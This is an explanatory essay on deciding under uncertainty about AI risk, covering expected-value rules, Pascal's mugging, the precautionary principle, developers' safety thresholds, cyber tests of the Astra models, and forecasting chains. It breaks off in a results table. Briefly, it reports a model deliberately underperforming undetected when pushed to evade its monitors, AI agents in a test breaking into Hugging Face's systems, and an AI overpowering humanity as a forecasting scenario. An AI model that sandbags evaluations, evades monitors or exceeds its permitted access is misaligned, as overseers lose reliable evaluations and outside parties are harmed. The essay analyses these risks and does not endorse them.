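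Both worried people and sceptics make mistakes when they confuse how likely a risk is with whether to act on it. A worried person may exaggerate a probability because they think nobody will act on a small one. A sceptic may show that a disaster is unlikely and conclude that no precaution is worth taking.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction r of a possible loss L. If the loss has probability p, the precaution saves p × r × L on average. It pays in expectation when this is more than C, which means when

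p > C / (r × L)

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a tenth of a possible loss of 1,000, it breaks even when the probability of the loss is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Someone who puts the probability at 2% should take the precaution, and someone who puts it at 0.5% should not, although both think the loss probably won't happen.

The cost and effectiveness of the measure matter as much as the probability. If the precaution cost only 0.01, the break-even probability would fall to 0.01%, so a risk too small to justify a ban may easily justify some research. If it cost 1 but prevented only a thousandth of the loss, the break-even probability would be 100%, so it could at best break even.

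*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to human extinction. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the paper's baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP if the risk over ten years is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. Under the paper's simplified formula, spending is not worthwhile when the risk is below about a third of 1%.

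These numbers are surprisingly high, considering that Jones counts only people alive today. But his figure for effectiveness is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety work removes. He finds that spending is not worthwhile in some scenarios, mostly those that combine a low risk with ineffective measures.

The rule also becomes less reliable when the possible loss is enormous, because for any cost and any probability above zero, some loss is large enough to justify the precaution. With the same cost of 1 and the same effectiveness of a tenth, a loss of 10¹⁸ lowers the break-even probability to 10⁻¹⁷. Anyone could therefore use the rule to demand money for a precaution by naming a big enough disaster.

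### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents this problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average. He values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over. In the original version by Yudkowsky, who named the problem, the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*.

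Pascal had a good defence earlier in the conversation. He gave a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000. If the probability Pascal assigns falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows, a bigger promise doesn't make the deal any better for him. Pascal loses this defence when he agrees to a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however generous.

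The defence works well against a stranger who makes up numbers, but it is weaker when there are independent reasons to think the stakes are large. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger who wants a free pint in a pub appeals to plausible facts about how long humanity's future could be, and to realistic but tiny credences about how an everyday action might affect it.

### Three ways to treat tiny probabilities

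Beckstead and Thomas (2020) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of value has to be reckless, timid or non-transitive, so none avoids Pascal's mugging without another drawback.

In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in 10²¹.

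- **Recklessness** means that a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize is better than any good that is certain. A reckless person takes all the trades and almost certainly dies that day.
- **Timidity** means that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A timid person might refuse to reduce the chance of saving some number of lives by 0.1%, even if the new plan would save a trillion times as many.
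- **Non-transitivity** means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A person with such preferences thinks each ticket better than the one before, but would still rather have the first than the last.

The same choice arises for losses, which matter more here. On a view that is reckless about losses, 1,000 years of certain suffering is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period of suffering. On a timid view, there may be a limit to how bad suffering can be. If 10¹⁰ people suffering for a year is already very close to that limit, it could be right to accept a coin toss in which heads makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer instead of 10¹⁰, just because tails gives one person two enjoyable days instead of one. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against this kind of timidity.

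Recklessness, which many philosophers call fanaticism, has its own technical problems. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) describes a gamble with an infinite expected value but only finite prizes. A fanatic who owns it knows they will want to pay $100 to swap whatever prize they get for a similar gamble. To prevent this, they pay $50 now to keep something they could have kept for free. Russell concludes that all the consistent views are very strange, and he does not know whether fanaticism is true. So nobody can dismiss a precaution against a very remote disaster just by calling it fanatical, or insist on it just by multiplying the disaster's probability by its size.

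### Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people instinctively treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains how he chose the threshold below which he ignores a probability. He used the St Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. Each possible n adds (1/2ⁿ) × $2ⁿ, or $1, to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, although half of all games pay only $2. Monton would pay $50 to play, which is the expected prize if only wins within the first 50 flips count. His threshold is therefore between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (one in 2 quadrillion).

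The main objection to any such threshold is that small probabilities can add up. Suppose everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, and an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of knocking it off course. Together they would have about a 63% chance of saving the world, but each person treats their own missile's chance as zero, so nobody fires. With a lower threshold, the same problem would arise for a larger number of missiles, each less likely to work.

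Beckstead and Thomas add that the answer can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. An extra year of life could count as one certain outcome or as a trillion slightly different ones, each with a probability below the threshold.

In its reply, Rethink Priorities distinguishes known chances from vague credences. The missiles have known chances, and there is little excuse for ignoring those. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is a number he came up with, and no evidence available to him could distinguish it from one in 100 quadrillion, just as nobody can reliably tell 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm with a ruler marked only in centimetres. On this view, people may round a probability down when it is too small for their evidence to measure.

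Even then, rounding down may be reckless if mistakes in one direction are much worse. Overestimating a missile's chances against an asteroid wastes some money, but underestimating them may lose the only chance to stop it, so there is reason to act on a figure from the upper end of the plausible range. That reason disappears if there is a similar chance that terrorists will steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. This seems the most sensible form of rounding down, though it replaces a fixed threshold with a judgement about the evidence.

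### Are estimates of AI risk that small?

The usual estimates of extinction risk from AI are far above Monton's threshold. A probability of 5% is 100 trillion times larger, and even one in a million is 2 billion times larger. Price sets aside the Pascal's mugging objection because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A critic who calls the concern a Pascal's mugging has to argue that those estimates are too high by an enormous factor.

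The case for saying yes is better if the probability in question is the difference one person can make. Suppose the risk is 5% and $100 billion of safety work would cut it by a tenth, to 4.5%. If every dollar helps equally, a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 20 billion. That is well below the threshold in the asteroid example, though still 100,000 times Monton's threshold.

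The EA Forum answers by comparing this to voting in an election, which few people regard as a mugging even though one vote hardly ever decides the result. The comparison seems right because small contributions to safety can add up, as votes and missiles do. The objection also matters less to a government, which can decide on the whole $100 billion at once.

Narrower scenarios may come closer to the threshold. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers the possibility that a deeper theory underlies quantum theory and would give major advantages in computing and machine learning. It argues that even a credence a thousand times lower than the author's would justify research, unless Pascal's mugging calls for a very large discount. It also warns against letting every new risk hypothesis paralyse us.

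### Rules that need no exact probability

Some decision rules avoid the argument about probabilities by looking only at what could happen. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out two of the best known. *Maximin* looks at the worst possible result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. *Minimax regret* looks at how much each option could fall short of the best choice:

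regret = best payoff available in a situation − payoff of the chosen option

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Unlike maximising expected value, neither rule needs a probability for every situation. Decision theory does not rank any of the three as more intelligent than the others.

In this invented example, a government has to decide whether to allow the release of a powerful AI system.

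| Option | Payoff if the AI is safe | Payoff if it is dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Limited release | 70 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin leads to no release, because nothing can then go wrong. Minimax regret leads to limited release, which is never more than 50 below the best option. If the chance of danger is 1%, full release has the highest expected value, at 89 against 68.8 for limited release. Limited release has the highest expected value when the chance of danger is between about 3% and 58%, and no release does above that.

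The two rules that don't use probabilities still depend on which situations people include. Suppose an official points out that there might be a pandemic that only this AI could stop. In that pandemic, no release would score −2,000, while the other two options would still score 100 and 70. The maximin choice would then change to limited release, even if the chance of the pandemic were one in a trillion. Maximin gives full weight to anything that nobody has ruled out, so people who use it can change the decision by thinking of another disaster.

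Dominitz and Manski think intelligence matters most in choosing which situations to consider. Including too few assumes knowledge that nobody has, while including too many discards credible information. This advice is sensible, but deciding which situations are realistic enough to include already requires a rough judgement of probability.

The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The break-even rule is consistent with this. But the weak version can't settle which option in the table to take, because it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective. A strong version forbids an activity until someone shows that it will not cause serious harm. That rules out the full release,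 and also the limited release if a loss of 50 counts as serious.

A common objection to the strong version is that it can forbid both acting and not acting. If the pandemic is counted, withholding the AI may also cause serious harm, and nobody can prove that it won't. The strong version then prohibits all three options, although the government has to choose one.

The best reply is to apply the principle only where there is a credible mechanism for harm and one option's worst credible result is much worse, or much harder to reverse, than those of the others. For example, a government could lift a mistaken ban the next year, but it might be unable to recall a dangerous system that had copied itself around the world. This version of the principle can give a clear answer, but only after someone has compared the dangers on both sides. When those dangers are similar in size, it gives no more guidance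 than the original.

### The Challenger and the burden of proof

Price thinks the burden of proof also depends on how much worse one error would be than the other. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries most of the burden because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. Emergency rooms reverse the burden for possible heart attacks, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a real one.

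His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers.

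NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. Price argues that, with lives at stake, the people who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe. He makes the same demand of those who dismiss extinction risk from AI, including the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". They need an extremely strong case, because wrongly ignoring the danger would do so much harm.

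This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but the Challenger engineers knew more than that a failure could not be ruled out. They had helped design the system and could name the part that would fail and the conditions that would cause it. Price acknowledges that the link between experts and danger is less direct for AI. He considers whether his principle would prohibit almost anything, and answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern.

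A delay of a few days would also have been a small loss compared with seven lives. How strong a case people need before acting should depend on the action. A low bar makes sense for funding research or inspecting a system, and a higher one for a worldwide ban.

Price goes further and suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to our species from AI. Hardly any argument about a new technology could show that a risk is this low, because the argument itself might be flawed. Requiring proof that AI meets this limit before going ahead would therefore be much like a ban. A ban may be the right policy, but justifying it requires comparing the harms of stopping with those of going ahead, as well as a rule about who has to prove what.

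### Waiting for information

Waiting can be worth a lot if it lets people find out which situation they are in. In the original table, with a 1% chance of danger, a full release has an expected value of 89. If the government could first learn for certain whether the AI was dangerous, it would release it only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.99 × 100, or 99. The information is therefore worth 10, and waiting for it is better than releasing now if the delay reduces expected value by less than 10.

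An imperfect test can still be useful. If a test catches 80% of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm, it cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous system from 1% to 0.2% and raises the expected value to 97. But a test is worth nothing if the government would release the AI whatever the result. Someone who asks for more time should be able to say what they expect to learn and which result would change the decision.

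The case for waiting is stronger when a mistake would be permanent. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible.

Waiting has victims too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if

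(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the cut-off would be 33%. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a far stricter limit, in which a social planner accepts a one-off risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. A person who cares about them loses much more from extinction, and so has a reason to wait longer. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead. He calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances, although at 58 he might gain from a quick success himself.

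The 97% cut-off applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, and its length depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, so it is best to launch soon, or never if the risk is high enough. The longest useful delays come when progress is between these extremes. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

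The break-even rule gives a rough version of the same trade-off. At 170,000 deaths a day, delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population, if superintelligence would have prevented them all. If we count only people alive today and value each life equally, the delay is worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. It would be worth it if a year of safety research cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but not if nobody learned anything that year.

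## "Cannot rule out" as a trigger in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers often have to decide how to treat a new model before they know how dangerous it is. Some have written policies for this that set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

When a model's test results are unclear, a developer could wait until someone shows that the model is over the threshold, or apply the stronger safeguards until someone shows that the model is below it. Anthropic chose the second rule in October 2024. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in early 2025 allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

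Under such a policy, a company that can't tell whether its model has crossed the threshold has to act as if it has. This turns the cannot-rule-out argument into a procedure. It also goes beyond the bare argument, because the developer has named a particular danger, decided beforehand what to do about it, and described the kind of evidence that would make the precaution unnecessary.

### Claude Opus 4

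Anthropic first used the rule this way in May 2025. It had released all its earlier models under baseline safeguards called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The next level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, was far enough below this threshold to need only ASL-2. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next, most advanced model even if nobody had shown it was necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

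That next model was Claude Opus 4. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work of making a weapon, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but it "could not rule out the need" and so released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution.

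Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. The weapons threshold above ASL-3 concerned models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. If the company had reasoned only that anything is possible, it would have had to put every model under its strictest safeguards. Instead, it used tests to distinguish these cases, so its decision about Opus 4 rested on some evidence that the model was close to the ASL-3 threshold.

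The safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate AI models checked users' messages and Claude's replies, and blocked a small class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it without safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A limited and reversible measure like this can pass the break-even rule at a much lower probability of harm than a ban could.

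### OpenAI's two precautionary steps

OpenAI did something similar in biology that summer. In June 2025 it described how it would strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

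The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical", the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

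On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

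If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. The precaution was right in this case, but one case isn't enough to tell how often such alarms are false.

### The wording in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes what a developer should be able to argue and no longer lists controls for each future level. For weapons that a novice might make, the developer should have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For sabotage by the AI itself, a simple case is enough while the risk is merely plausible, but developers will probably need more evidence as the risk "becomes harder to rule out".

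These recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them if its competitors do not. It separately lists what it plans to do regardless of what they do, including keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

OpenAI used the High and Critical thresholds for Astra, but it was already changing the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. In November OpenAI published safeguards for three stages, from research to outside release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include training models without an internet connection and the ability to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

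### What a run of failures can exclude

Both companies need tests that can show a model to be below a threshold. Suppose a model fails at a task in all of n independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

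p ≈ 3/n

Sixty failures therefore put the upper limit on the success rate at 5%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. A model with a success rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. This doesn't mean that someone should be 95% sure the rate is below the limit, since how sure they should be also depends on their prior.

A 5% success rate may be far from safe. If failure has little consequence for an attacker and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

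The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Sixty attempts might consist of ten at each of six tasks. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, as GPT-5 did on about two-thirds of METR's tasks near its time horizon, the repeats add nothing and there are effectively only six trials. The formula is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact limit is 39%.

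### Why the real limit may be higher

Even a perfectly calculated limit applies only to the model as the testers used it. An attacker might give it better instructions, better tools or more time. In the history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in April 2026 that results on its simulated cyberattacks kept improving with more computing, up to the largest amount it allowed. It expected even more computing to improve them further.

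The tasks may also differ from real use. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Decoder reports that a newer version later completed the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Unrealistic tests can also overstate a model's ability. AISI's simulated networks were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

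A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI saw this mostly under such instructions, and found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But a model that would hide an ability would fail the test whether or not it had that ability, so the likelihood ratio of each failure would be close to 1, and running the test 300 times instead of 60 would hardly help.

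### The cyber tests of April and December 2026

A sound test result can still go out of date quickly, because it applies to one model and developers keep releasing new ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

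AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest, which had stronger security and no planted way in. By 1 December, both Astra models had solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

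Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for the newer model. By the same arithmetic, 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower limit of about 78% on its success rate. That figure applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

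OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High instead of Critical, and the model's failures on AISI's test were consistent with that rating. Those failures gave no reason to expect the next generation to fail too. A developer that has ruled out a danger for one model has to test the next one as well, or leave a margin wide enough to cover the improvement it expects.

### Acting on an expected capability

Anthropic has gone further with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

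The company has since revised the threshold several times. Under the July version, a developer meets it if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

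Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not by itself meet this definition, because it need not double the rate of progress.

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

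Expecting the doubling is a stronger claim than being unable to rule it out, because the company has to think it is coming. The policy does not specify how confident the company must be. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because safeguards take time to build, and if a company waited to measure a full year of doubled progress, the extra year's worth of progress would already have happened. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast about models they have never seen.

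Development doesn't automatically stop when a model meets the threshold. Anthropic commits to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. It also requires at least one outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits important information from its public version.

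### Criticisms and the developers' replies

One complaint is that the thresholds are too vague, since people can disagree in good faith about when a model "significantly" helps a novice. Anthropic has partly conceded this. It had hoped that thresholds would give the industry clear points for joint action, but AiNews reports that it found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. It defends flexible wording on the grounds that fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. That is a fair reason to update the tests, but vaguer thresholds also make it easier for a company to interpret an awkward result in its own favour.

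Policies can also be vague about what the developer will do when a model crosses a threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 framework was not much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. The events of August 2026 support this to some extent, since OpenAI was still building and testing some of the necessary protections after it found that Astra might be Critical.

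Critics also object that the developers have too much discretion. They run most of the tests, interpret the results and can rewrite the rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In 2023 the company also promised to define ASL-4, including warning-sign tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. By May 2025 it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed tests. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant dangers came mainly from users who bypassed the safeguards rather than from theft by employees. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

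Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now lets at least 200 employees see its complete risk reports, and commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. Anthropic may well be right about how rivals affect the total risk, but a competitor's release is not evidence that a model is safe. A company that relaxes its safeguards because of competitors should say that it is accepting the risk for the sake of something else. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain its reasoning in such cases.

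The burden of the precautions may also outweigh their benefit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. If two companies treat equally capable models differently, one may be too cautious or the other too careless, and the comparison doesn't show which.

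Some of the expense and delay caused by such precautions is now public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It did this partly because of Astra and partly because AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had, in a separate incident, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

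The most serious harm from such limits may be to people trying to prevent attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. OpenAI started with a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders and reduce unnecessary interruptions over time. Anthropic likewise exempts some vetted users from its filters. These exemptions are worth having because an attacker using another model might find the flaws that defenders cannot find in time.

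## How forecasters use these arguments

Someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe has to estimate how likely each event in a chain is, while a developer that tests a model for one dangerous ability has only one question to answer. Either of the two arguments can change the forecaster's estimate for one event without changing the others.

### A catastrophe in three steps

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a superintelligence takes control from humanity this century. They might split this into three steps:

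1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. It has goals that would lead it to harm humanity.
3. It can overpower human opposition.

For illustration, say they think there is a 0.5 chance that somebody builds it, a 0.3 chance that it then has harmful goals, and a 0.3 chance that a system with such goals could overpower us. The probability of the whole chain is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5%

The forecaster then hears an unbounded-capability argument and is completely convinced that a superintelligence would win any conflict. They change the last number to 1, which raises the total to 15%, more than three times its earlier value. The argument can't raise the total any further, because it gives no information about whether anyone will build the system or what goals it would have. If the forecaster had started with 0.9 for the last step, the same argument would only have raised the total from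 13.5% to 15%.

Forecasters usually use a cannot-rule-out argument to set a minimum for one of the probabilities in an estimate. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of harmful goals at 1%, which makes the total risk 0.15%. Someone objects that nobody can be that sure about the goals of a system that doesn't exist yet, so the sceptic raises the 1% to 10%. The total rises tenfold, to 1.5%, though nobody has learned anything about AI. The sceptic may have been overconfident before, but needs a reason for choosing 10% as much as for choosing 1%.

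### What can go wrong with multiplying

The steps usually depend on one another. Suppose half of all possible superintelligences come from a rushed project, where the chance of harmful goals is 0.5 and the chance of overpowering us is also 0.5. The other half come from a careful project, where both chances are 0.1. The averages are 0.3 and 0.3, the same as in the original calculation. But the probability of the whole chain is now

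0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.065, or 6.5%

This is higher than 4.5% because most systems with harmful goals come from the rushed project, where people are also least prepared to resist. The forecaster should have given the last step about 0.43 instead of 0.3. Forecasters can easily miss this if they think about each step separately.

The chain also covers only one route to disaster. A person could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power, or people could gradually hand control to many weaker systems. If those routes have a combined probability of 3% and don't overlap with the first, the total is 7.5%.

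Finally, anyone can lower an estimate by adding steps. A sceptic might say that to overpower us an AI must get money, copy itself, obtain weapons, avoid detection and defeat the people who respond. Giving each of these an even chance looks generous, but multiplying them gives 3%, which lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe to about 0.5%. But an AI that had managed the first four would have a much better than even chance at the fifth, and it might not need weapons if people already relied on it for everything. Someone who wants a frightening number can do the same with survival, by listing many things that all have to go right. Forecasters can check for this by also estimating the chance of the whole step directly. If the direct estimate is 30% and the product of the parts is 3%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

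Every number after the first is a conditional forecast, an estimate of what happens if something else happens. AI systems may not be much help with these yet. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

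The largest attempt to get careful estimates of this kind was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its 169 participants were split roughly evenly between superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and experts on the various dangers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate.

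In the tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, but the groups didn't converge.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on either median. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% estimate in the background material as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go above it. Another complained of low-effort answers. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

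Shorter-term questions are easier to check. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
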